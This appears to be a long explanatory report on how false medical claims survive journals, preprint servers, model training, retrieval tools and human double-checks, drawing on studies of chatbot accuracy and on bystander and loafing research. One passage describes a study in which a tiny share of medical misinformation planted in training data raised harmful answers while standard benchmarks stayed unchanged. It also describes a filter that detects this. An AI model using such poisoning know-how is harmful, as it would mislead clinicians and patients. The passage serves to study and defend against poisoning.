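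The first two references should have raised a doubt. The paper cites the first to define the condition, but that reference is about ectopia cordis, a real and very rare disorder in which the heart grows outside the body. The second does define ectopia cordis interna, but gives no source. Nobody at the journal seems to have followed this up. A physician unconnected with the journal discovered the joke by searching for the images with Google Lens, a free image-search tool.

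Medicine retracted the paper on 22 August, a week after Retraction Watch's story. The corresponding author had called the resemblance a coincidence, but then admitted the case was fake. He told Retraction Watch that someone outside medicine had supplied the details and documents, and that none of the authors had been involved in the patient's care. If so, the authors had not checked the case either.

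The publisher then examined five other case reports by the same corresponding author and retracted those too, although he stands by them. Larkin (2025), a senior publisher at the company, gave the reasons in an email to him. The five reports had 39 coauthors from 14 institutions, none in the country where he worked. None of the reports named the hospital where the case arose, and some credited authors with obtaining funding but acknowledged no funding. An editor could have seen all this before publication by reading the author lists, but the publisher looked only after an outsider had caught the problem with the first paper.

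### Where a retraction notice goes

A publisher normally posts a retraction notice with the article. Other services then have to add the retraction to their own records. The Retraction Watch Database, which listed more than 60,000 retractions in August 2025, is now part of Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly papers. A search company can compare its collection with that list, but it has to do so regularly. A doctor who saved the PDF last year will not see the notice unless she looks the paper up again.

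Preprints have the same problem. When authors withdraw a paper from medRxiv, the server posts a statement on the paper's page and adds a "Withdrawn" watermark to the PDF of every version. The original remains available, and Google, Semantic Scholar and other services will already have indexed it. Readers can ask medRxiv to alert them if a preprint's status changes, but few would think to do this for a paper they trust. Preprints.org requires authors to accept that their papers may remain on other websites.

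The delay before a notice appears can matter even more. Medicine retracted the Tin Man report within two months, before any other paper had cited it. But in 2021 the journal Scientific Programming had published the same joke X-ray as a picture of a newborn with breathing trouble. Retraction Watch's *Second study using ‘Tin Man Syndrome’ X-ray under scrutiny* (2025) reported that two papers had cited that article. The journal's publisher, Wiley, began investigating in September 2025 after Retraction Watch raised the matter. According to a reader who quoted the notice, the retraction came on 10 February 2026, so the article had carried no notice for more than four years.

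Most papers with fabricated references are never retracted. When Topaz and colleagues conducted their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. A low retraction rate is therefore weak evidence that a journal's papers are sound. Cureus reports that it has retracted 227 of the 108,394 articles it published up to April 2026, or 0.2%, but that rate depends heavily on how thoroughly anyone looked for errors.

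Even a prompt notice may not correct the claim itself. According to Medicine's notice on the Tin Man report, the authors could not provide the necessary documents, which casts doubt on the case. Someone who read only the notice would not learn that the disease is a joke. Another case report still cites Skalski's post as genuine and repeats his remark that a physician named Nohear Lubdub described a similar patient in the 1800s.

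### The case for light screening

The servers have good reasons to screen lightly. Journals often take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper, and in an epidemic doctors may need the results sooner. Volunteers do much of the screening, and most authors are honest. The Publication Plan's *What does the future hold for preprints* (2025) warns that heavier moderation could make servers too expensive to run and shut out disadvantaged researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's monthly limit ties how much science becomes public to the time moderators have, when researchers using AI can now get from a question to a result in days. The bioRxiv preprints show that peer review would not reliably fix the references anyway.

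All this assumes that readers know what they are reading. medRxiv states prominently on every preprint that it has not been peer reviewed and that clinicians should not base decisions directly on it, and also stamps the PDF. This is a reasonable safeguard for a doctor reading the PDF. But medRxiv also provides the full text free in a format meant for text mining, because it believes open access should extend to machines, and a retrieval system that cuts this text into chunks can lose the warning.

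The Preprints.org editors are right that AI developers should deal with this, since the servers do not control what a model receives. The servers could still make the warning harder to lose, for example by repeating it in every section of the machine-readable text, which would not delay papers or take up moderators' time. This might not be enough, since chatbots repeated the bixonimania claim even though the first preprint stated in its results that it was made up. There is a good case for requiring peer review before posting papers that recommend a dose or a treatment, as Preprints.org was prepared to do for weakly supported COVID-19 treatments. There is also a good case for asking at least one referee to compare the recommendation with the trial protocol.

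## What model developers and retrieval vendors check

The editors of Preprints.org expect AI developers to stop chatbots from treating unreviewed papers as established science. Developers check the text they train on, and retrieval vendors check the documents they supply, but mostly for writing quality, relevance and proper citation. Testing a model on medical questions is closer to a factual check, though it covers only the claims somebody thought to test.

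### How developers filter training text

The companies behind the leading models publish few details of their training data, but groups that release open datasets have described the usual steps. They start with an archive such as Common Crawl, strip out menus and computer code, and filter what remains.

One filter removes duplicates. It reduces each document to a short numerical fingerprint and keeps only one copy when fingerprints match or nearly match. This saves computing time and makes the model less likely to memorise text that appears on thousands of pages. The filter doesn't check whether the copy it keeps is true. If ten websites report the same false claim in their own words, their fingerprints differ and all ten stay.

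Another filter scores quality. Simple rules discard pages that are very short or full of repeated words. A small model then scores the rest by how closely they resemble text the developer considers good, such as encyclopedia articles or textbooks. Medical papers tend to score well because they have complete sentences and technical vocabulary. The bixonimania preprints would probably have scored well too, even though they mention Starfleet Academy.

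Developers also keep lists of sources. They block known spam sites and give extra weight to collections such as Wikipedia and PubMed Central. This is the closest they come to judging reliability, but they judge the site as a whole, so they would include the paper with the mistyped antibiotic dose because of its journal's reputation.

Developers probably could not do much better at this stage, because training sets run to trillions of words and nobody has a list of true statements to compare them with. Some false text is also worth keeping. An article that debunks a vaccine myth has to state the myth, and a model that had never seen the myth would be worse at recognising it.

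Still, a small amount of false text can do damage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful responses to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, but the model scored as well as before on standard language tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the change.

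Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The filter caught 91.9% of the unsafe responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. This is a factual check because it compares claims with evidence, but it can only catch errors about relations the graph contains. A graph that links the antibiotic to the infection it treats might not include a dose for children.

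### What medical training and testing add

After the first stage, developers train the model further on example answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. Some of the people rating medical answers may be doctors, who can mark an answer down if they recognise a wrong dose, so this stage can correct false claims that the filters let through. Developers also use it to train general habits, such as asking about other symptoms or sending someone with chest pain to hospital. But the raters see only a tiny sample of the questions the model could be asked, and they may not know the right dose of every drug for a 20 kg child.

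Developers then test the model on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with agreed answers, often taken from medical exams. This checks the model's factual accuracy on those questions. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's new model achieved the first perfect score on one such benchmark. The score is good evidence that the model knows mainstream medicine, but weak evidence about a claim that appears in a single paper, because the benchmark almost certainly has no question about it.

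Independent researchers can often test a product only after the public has started using it. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people on how urgently they need care. The first independent safety evaluation came out on 23 February. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases.

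### Made-up terms and a one-line caution

Benchmarks mostly use questions whose premises are true. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a premise is false. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. After physicians checked the cases, the researchers gave them to six models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

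The models failed 66% of the time on average. When the researchers added a line to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate, the average fell to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six, went from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to give their most predictable answer made no significant difference, so randomness alone didn't explain the failures.

In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, one of the senior researchers says a cautionary line cut errors "nearly in half". That overstates the result for the six models together, whose failures fell by a third. A vendor or hospital can add such a line to every question at almost no cost, and probably should. But the line gives the model no evidence about which detail is wrong, and a model that becomes more suspicious of everything might also doubt a real but rare disease.

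The high failure rate also gives more reason to suspect that chatbots would have described bixonimania to users who named it even if nobody had posted the preprints.

In a follow-up described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the team sent more than a million prompts to nine models. Some prompts contained a real hospital discharge summary with one false recommendation added, and others contained health myths from Reddit. One discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice. The researchers concluded that the way a claim is written affects whether these models accept it more than its correctness does. If so, the models are especially likely to accept a false claim from a medical paper, because it is written the way true ones are.

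Reminders still help newer models, but only partly. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on an experiment with 20 models and prepared clinical instructions. Brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices in 19 of the models, and the overall rate fell from 16.6% to 10.1%. The experiment measured something different from the tests with made-up terms, so the lower rates do not show that models have improved since 2025.

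### From the index to the citation

A retrieval vendor has an advantage over the developer because it handles separate documents and can look up where each came from. It makes four decisions on the way to an answer and could take a paper's status into account in any of them.

| Step | What the vendor decides | How it could use the paper's status |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Which documents to collect | Store "preprint" or "retracted" with the document and update it regularly |
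| Ranking | Which passages to prefer | Exclude retracted papers and move preprints down |
| Passing text to the model | Which passages to include, and with what labels | Repeat the label in every passage |
| Citation | Which source to attach to each sentence | Look up the source again just before showing the answer |

According to UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*, OpenEvidence's index draws on PubMed and two leading medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA. This selection keeps out most unreliable material. PubMed marks retracted papers and preprints in its records, so a vendor that copies the records can copy the marks too.

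Retrieval software ranks passages higher when they closely match the question, and it may also favour recent papers or well-known journals. None of these criteria favours a true passage over a false one on the same subject, and people who want their pages found can write them to match likely questions.

Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots about stem cells as a treatment for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from five cities and got 5,025 links. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that 23.4% of the links led to businesses selling treatments and only 3.7% led to government and other public institutions. About one in six of the commercial links went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy that doesn't involve stem cells.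 The researchers believe these clinics put up pages about stem cells purely to appear in searches.

Businesses selling treatments made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. All six had the same internet to choose from, so the companies' choices about where to search and which sources to prefer must matter a lot. But the researchers counted types of source rather than false statements, and a chatbot can cite a clinic's page while warning that the treatment is unproven.

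**Passing text to the model.** The vendor's software pastes the chosen passages into the prompt, and any of that text can influence the answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled advertisement for a drug raised the share of answers that chose that drug from 35% to 47.6%. Models may well give too much weight to a passage marked "not peer reviewed" too, so leaving a doubtful passage out is safer than labelling it.

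**Citation.** Some systems have the model write its references as it goes, and others use separate software to match finished sentences to passages. Both methods give the vendor a short list of sources, each of which it can look up in about a second. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking them in real time against Crossref or PubMed's retraction notices. They favour checking after the model has written its answer, because nobody can remove retracted information from a model that has already learned it.

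This last look-up is the best place to catch a retraction, since it uses the paper's status at the moment the doctor asks. If the antibiotic paper has been retracted, the vendor has to remove the dose along with the reference, or the doctor will get the same false claim with no source. The software would have to rewrite the answer without that paper.

### Perfect citations for a false dose

Vendors and researchers often grade citations with two measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they follow. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations support:

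- precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations
- recall = supported sentences ÷ all sentences

A vendor needs to measure both precision and recall, because an answer can score perfectly on one and poorly on the other. If only one sentence in a ten-sentence answer is supported, by a single good reference, the answer has perfect precision but 10% recall. If every sentence has one good reference and one irrelevant one, the answer has perfect recall but 50% precision.

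Suppose that the doctor on the children's ward gets an answer of three sentences, each followed by a citation of the antibiotic paper:

1. Give children 10 mg per kilogram of body weight three times a day.
2. For a child who weighs 20 kg, this is 200 mg per dose.
3. The most common side effect in the trial was diarrhoea.

The dose in the first sentence comes from the paper's table, the second sentence follows by simple arithmetic, and the paper reports the side effect in the third. The dose is three times too high, but the answer still scores 3/3 on precision, because every citation supports its sentence, and 3/3 on recall, because every sentence has support.

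Suppose the model had instead written the right dose, "10 mg per kilogram per day, split into three doses" and "about 67 mg per dose", with the same citations. Both sentences would contradict the paper's table, so precision and recall would both fall to 1/3. A vendor that chose between the two answers by these scores would pick the dangerous one.

The measures are still useful because many systems score poorly on them. On a strict count, DeepSeek-V4's precision in *OpenBioRQ* was 41%. Scoring requires reading each sentence beside its source, so vendors often use a second language model instead of people, and that model may make the same mistakes as the first.

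### Retracted papers in answers

Retracted papers are the easiest case for a vendor because someone else has already checked them and published the result, but the tools researchers tested in 2025 still handled them badly.

Labenbacher and colleagues chose the ten most cited retracted papers and the five most recent retractions. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best and got all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. Microsoft Copilot included 2 of the 15 in its overviews and lists without a warning, while SciSpace, a tool sold for research, included 8. Repeating a question to Consensus, another research tool, changed its score about a quarter of the time.

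The figures for overviews probably overstate how well some tools detect retractions, because a tool passes if it leaves out the retracted paper, even if it never found the paper. The direct question about retraction avoids this problem, and most of the tools failed to answer it correctly or completely.

The researchers tested OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health. It did well in the overviews but was poor at identifying retracted papers. This may be because the company removes retracted papers from its index without telling the model why they are missing. That would protect a doctor who asks a general question, but one who asks about a retracted paper by name would get no warning.

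Yao and colleagues asked a different kind of question about their 93 retracted stem-cell papers. They gave each paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it, so a good answer would identify the paper and mention the retraction. ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in roughly three-fifths of those. Grok 3 used one in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-v3 used a retracted paper only once, because it was inventing references instead.

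None of the three models wrongly described any of 20 sound papers as retracted. The sample is small, but it suggests that doctors should take a retraction warning seriously, though the absence of one means very little.

### Audits of whole answers, and what has improved

Another way to check a chatbot is to ask it health questions and have experts grade the answers. Researchers did this in February 2025 with Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok, and published the results in the journal BMJ Open in April 2026. They asked each chatbot 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject graded the answers. A "problematic" answer was one that could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional advice to ineffective treatment or harm.

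The experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They refused to answer only twice. Their references had a median completeness score of 40%, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list.

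According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The figure of half is therefore not the share of everyday health answers that are bad. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended questions. Closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced far fewer. Medical exams mostly use closed questions, so a model's exam score may overstate how well it answers patients.

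Grok produced more highly problematic answers than chance would predict in this audit, but it cited the fewest treatment sellers in the Simon Fraser study. Both results can be true, since the studies used different questions and were published more than six months apart. Together they suggest that a chatbot's choice of sources is a poor guide to the quality of its answers.

Newer models seem to do better, at least on ordinary questions. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, researchers collected 11 answers about a wrist injury from each of four chatbots. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. The researchers judged no answer potentially harmful. Some of the difference from the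 BMJ Open audit must come from the questions, since the wrist questions weren't meant to trick the chatbots.

References have improved less evenly. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, from August 2026, reports that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, depending on the set of answers, as were between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. These results are far worse than those of most models in *OpenBioRQ*, probably because a model that searches can copy a reference from a page instead of reconstructing it from memory.

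Medical journals have not caught up with the models released in the second half of 2026. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* (Luo, Cao and Ding, 2026) tested two earlier models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1 July. For later models, the clearest medical result is OpenEvidence's perfect benchmark score in September. The later models very likely also make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions. It is much less certain that they are better at rejecting a false claim in a real paper, because even a very capable model needs some evidence against the claim.

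Chatbots sometimes go wrong even when that evidence exists. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published its corrections. The claims were about subjects such as wars and the royal family rather than medicine, but the results suggest that the quick correction of bixonimania after Nature's report was partly luck.

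### Who has to check, according to the terms of use

Developers and vendors say in the terms users accept when opening an account that the person who receives an answer should check it. Examples include OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside Europe, and Microsoft's terms for Copilot, quoted in TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*. Among products for clinicians, OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025) can be compared with the terms of DynaMed (2025), a medical reference service with staff-written evidence summaries and now an AI tool, Dyna AI.

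| Product | What the user must do | What the company promises about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Evaluate answers for accuracy before using or sharing them, with human review where appropriate | Nothing; answers may be wrong |
| Copilot (TechDaily) | Avoid relying on it for important advice | Nothing; it is "for entertainment purposes only" |
| OpenEvidence | Take sole responsibility for evaluating the information | No warranty of accuracy, correctness or completeness |
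| Dyna AI (DynaMed) | Assess answers before relying on them, including by human review | No warranty; medical professionals have reviewed the service's other content but not the AI's answers |

OpenAI also forbids using an answer about a person to make medical decisions about that person. Read literally, this rule would stop a parent from acting on ChatGPT's answer about a child's dose. Google similarly tells users of its research assistant NotebookLM, in terms quoted by ConductAtlas, to evaluate all output carefully and not to rely on it for medical purposes.

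Contracts can pass the duty to check accuracy down several layers. A vendor that builds on OpenAI's models accepts OpenAI's *Business Terms*, and one undated version makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of the output. The vendor's own terms can then make the clinician solely responsible. Neither contract requires anyone to record whether the check took place.

The companies give reasons for this. OpenAI points to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", meaning that a model produces likely text and will sometimes be wrong. DynaMed describes AI as an emerging technology that can give inaccurate or harmful answers. Both are right, and no company could honestly promise perfect accuracy. But a known rate of error is also a reason for the company to check more.

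A better argument for OpenEvidence and DynaMed is that a clinician must assess each patient individually. No vendor can know whether this child has a kidney problem or already takes another drug. That justifies leaving the clinician to decide whether a dose suits the patient, but it doesn't explain why the clinician should also have to discover that the paper's table is wrong, when the vendor has the paper and the clinician sees only a sentence from it.

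Cost is presumably another reason companies don't accept full responsibility for every answer, since they would have to charge far more or answer far fewer questions. OpenEvidence is free for verified clinicians in the United States, and its terms limit the company's total liability to $100. It describes its limits on damages as fundamental to its bargain with the user. OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater.

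Users get a different impression elsewhere. Massachusetts Medical Society's *MMS Corporate Supporter* page promotes OpenEvidence as a tool that clinicians trust for "high-stakes clinical decisions at the point of care". Under OpenEvidence's terms, the information is for educational and informational purposes only. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports on a Stanford-led study that found medical disclaimers in AI answers declined significantly between 2022 and 2025. People are much more likely to see a warning beside an answer than one in a contract they accepted months ago.

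DynaMed at least advises clinicians to read the product information sheet that comes with each drug they plan to prescribe. For the antibiotic, this would probably expose the error in a few minutes, if the sheet gives a dose for children. The vendor could check the paper against the sheet once, when it adds the paper to its index, so that every doctor who asks about the drug doesn't have to.

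## Why people check less when someone else is also checking

Most of the layers described so far leave the factual check to somebody else. People who know that others are checking tend to check less themselves, and sometimes the second checker adds almost nothing, so asking every layer to check may help less than expected. If the journal, the vendor, the hospital and the doctor each had to check the antibiotic dose, an error would have to get past four checks instead of none, but each check might be less careful than if it were the only one.

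### A seizure over the intercom

Research on this effect began with emergencies. After Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964, a newspaper reported that 38 witnesses had watched without helping. The report was inaccurate, but it prompted two psychologists to test whether people are less likely to help when there are more witnesses.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané put students alone in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. In a later turn, he began to stammer, begged for help and choked, and his microphone went dead about two minutes after the turn began. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing.

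| Others the student believed were listening | Reported the seizure before the voice cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether he was all right. Those in the larger groups said they knew others were listening but that this didn't affect what they did.

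Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders to an emergency share both the duty to help and any blame for not helping. A bystander who can't see the others may also assume that one of them is already helping. When a layer in a medical chain relies on a check it assumes another layer has done, it makes the same kind of assumption, and it is about as poorly placed as the students in their experiment to find out whether it is right.

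The victim does have more potential helpers in a larger group. If each of n people helps with probability P, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. By the time the voice cut off, this chance was 85% for one listener, 1 − 0.38² = 86% for two and 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% for five, so the extra listeners made almost no difference. After six minutes the same formula gives 99% for five listeners, but by then every student who believed she was the only listener had reported the seizure.

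### Not looking, and looking badly

Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to feel less obliged to act when others could act too. Social loafing is a different problem, in which people put less effort into a task because the result is shared and no one sees how hard each person works.

The oldest evidence for loafing comes from rope pulling. In 1913, Ringelmann found that pairs pulled 7% less hard than their members' combined ability would predict, and groups of eight 51% less (recounted in Bertović, 2016, *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*). Bad coordination could explain some of that, but Ingham and colleagues repeated the test in 1974 and found that people also pulled less hard when they only believed that others were pulling with them.

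In the antibiotic example, diffusion of responsibility would leave the trial protocol unopened because each referee expects the other to open it. With social loafing, a referee would open the protocol but skim past the dose. The journal would report two referees in both cases. Telling one referee that she alone must check the dose should prevent diffusion, but she might still loaf if nobody will see how well she checked.

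### The volunteer's dilemma

People can behave like this without being lazy or confused. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which one person's effort is enough for everyone, but each player would rather someone else made it.

Suppose that n layers each decide, without seeing what the others do, whether to check a claim. A check costs K. If at least one layer checks, the error is caught and every layer gains U, which is more than K. A single layer then faces these payoffs:

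| | Somebody else checks | Nobody else checks |
|---|---|---|
| This layer checks | U − K | U − K |
| This layer skips | U | 0 |

Neither checking nor skipping is always better for a layer. An arrangement in which one layer always checks and the others never do would be stable, but layers that don't communicate can't choose which one checks. Game theorists therefore usually study the case where identical layers all skip with the same probability, q.

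For a layer to be willing to do sometimes one thing and sometimes the other, checking and skipping must be worth the same on average. Checking is worth U − K. Skipping is worth U unless all the other n − 1 layers skip too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). So:

- U − K = U × (1 − q^(n−1))
- q^(n−1) = K/U
- q = (K/U)^(1/(n−1))

Nobody checks if all n layers skip, and the probability of that is q^n = (K/U)^(n/(n−1)).

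If a check costs a fifth of what it is worth, K/U is 0.2:

| Layers | Chance that each one skips | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

A single layer always checks, because it gains U − K by checking and nothing by skipping. With more layers, checking and skipping are equally worthwhile for each layer only if there is a 20% chance that all the others skip, however many others there are. Each layer therefore skips more often as layers are added, and the chance that nobody checks rises towards 20%.

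By skipping some checks, each layer gets U − K on average, the same as if it checked every time. If the layers agreed on one checker, that layer would still get U − K and the rest would get the full U.

### How well the game fits people and chains

Experiments confirm only part of this theory. Individuals usually volunteer less in larger groups. But Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, points out that large groups nearly always get a volunteer, although the theory predicts that they will fail to get one more often than small groups.

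One likely reason is that some people want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017), Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo told all but one member of a group that they had received a $10 bonus, and asked who would give up part of it for the member who had not. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment instead of waiting to see whether someone else would pay. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the group would learn who had paid, and lowest when it cost $4 and the group would not find out. At $4, about 40% refused even when they were the only person who could help.

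Medicine also has eager volunteers, such as the physician who ran the Tin Man scans through Google Lens. They are valuable, but they check whatever interests them, often after publication, so a hospital can't rely on them.

Most of the game's other assumptions also fail in a chain of organisations, so 13% is not an estimate of the share of medical claims that go unchecked. For example, the layers are not alike. A preprint server would have to pay for expert checks on thousands of papers, and a vendor whose terms cap its liability at $100 may lose little when a dose is wrong. A layer whose K is greater than its U will never check, whatever the others do. The parent has the most to lose and is probably the least able to check. Guha cites work by Healy and Pate in which unequal costs increased volunteering, although the players still had trouble coordinating.

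The layers also act one after another. If each could see whether an earlier layer had checked, the last would know when no one else had, and would check. The earlier layers would expect this and leave the job to the last, which is roughly where the companies' terms of use already put it. But a doctor who gets a dose with a reference can't see whether the vendor checked it, so coming last doesn't tell her whether she is the only one checking.

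The most worrying difference is in what people at each layer believe. In the game, all players judge correctly how often the others skip, but the K&L Gates associate wrongly believed that somebody had already checked the outline's citations. People who are certain of an earlier check will always skip their own. If people at every layer are certain, nobody checks, and making a check easier won't change that unless it takes no effort at all.

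Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only in the version of the game where players can communicate freely. The lawyers could have communicated with a single email.

### Pairs in a simulated control room

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have tested whether people make less effort when they share the job of checking a machine. The first experiment described here comes from Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). In it, 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals and exchanged coolant while an automated system diagnosed the state of a series of 144 reaction chambers. Fully checking a diagnosis meant clicking on two readings. The researchers said the system was reliable but not perfect, although it never failed.

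Some participants worked alone. The others met a partner who would supposedly monitor the same chambers from the next desk, behind a partition. They learned that only the team's result would count. Each partner still had their own chemicals and coolant to look after.

| | Full checks out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 |
| One person with a partner | 84.56 |
| Both partners together, counting each chamber once | 125.00 |

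People with a partner made about a quarter fewer checks. Together the two covered more chambers than one person alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). If each had kept checking at the solo rate, independently of the other, they would have covered about 137 chambers. The experiment was small enough to miss a modest real gain from adding a second person, but it does show that any gain was much smaller than a manager would expect from doubling the staff.

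The gap also widened during the session. People working alone gradually checked slightly more, perhaps because they got quicker at the other tasks, while people with a partner checked slightly less. The pairs were clearly ahead for about the first eight minutes, but then their lead almost vanished, apart from one later four-minute stretch. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan in which loafing can make a large enough crew less reliable than one person.

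Cymek ran two more experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), this time with a system that did fail. People who shared the job found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined result was no better than one person's. Another group also had partners but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They did about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person. So having a partner made people slacken only when nobody would distinguish their work from their partner's.

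### Checking after somebody else

The pairs in those experiments worked side by side, but in a chain the checks come one after another. Cymek and Manzey tested sequential checking in 2022 by having two people inspect the quality of chemical products in turn. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) reports that second inspectors who saw that the first made almost no errors checked less and less over time. They missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

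*Lean back or lean in?* replaced the first inspector with a robot arm. The researchers asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and bad soldering in pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the computer could record where each student looked and for how long. About half the students got boards on which the robot had supposedly already marked the defects. Its marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects.

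Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, against 4.2 for those working alone. Yet both groups uncovered about the same amount of each board and spent about the same time on it. The researchers suggest that those who followed the robot were looking without really seeing. If so, a record that a doctor opened a reference and kept it on screen for a minute would be weak evidence that she checked the dose.

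This result is weaker than the others because it rests on five defects and the difference is significant only on a one-sided test. Loafing may also not be the cause. The students with the robot had seen no unmarked defect for over an hour and may have stopped expecting one. That would be closer to automation complacency, the habit of monitoring a machine too little because it has usually been right. A doctor reading answers from a good medical AI tool would be in the same position, whichever explanation is correct.

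### When two nurses check a dose

Hospitals have relied on second checkers for decades. For many drugs, and especially for children, a second nurse has to check the medicine before the first one gives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works from the original evidence without knowing the first nurse's result. If she has already seen or heard that result, the check is primed, as when the first nurse hands her a syringe and asks, "That's 200 mg, isn't it?"

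Westbrook and colleagues watched what nurses do in practice, in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these:

| Second check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
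| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses clearly did not ignore the rule, but the odds of an error were only 11% lower when a required double-check was done than when it was not, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every thousand doses. That is a lot of nursing time for a benefit too small or uncertain to detect. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work any better.

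Where double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Nurses who choose to ask a colleague may have a real doubt and want an answer. They may also be more careful in general, and an observational study can't fully separate these explanations.

Even an independent check by a nurse might not have caught the false antibiotic dose, because the nurses mostly checked whether the dose matched its source. The observers identified errors by comparing what each nurse gave with the patient's medical record. If the doctor had prescribed three times too much, a nurse who gave exactly that would presumably not have been counted as making an error.

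### Why the second check becomes a formality

Working conditions can also explain poor double-checks, even when nobody is loafing. Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, observed three English children's wards for 230 hours and found that the formal checks on prescribing and giving medicines did not fit the way staff worked. On one ward, a computer trolley took up so much of the medicines room that two nurses struggled to work there together. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks when they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, had no free colleague or thought the risk was low.

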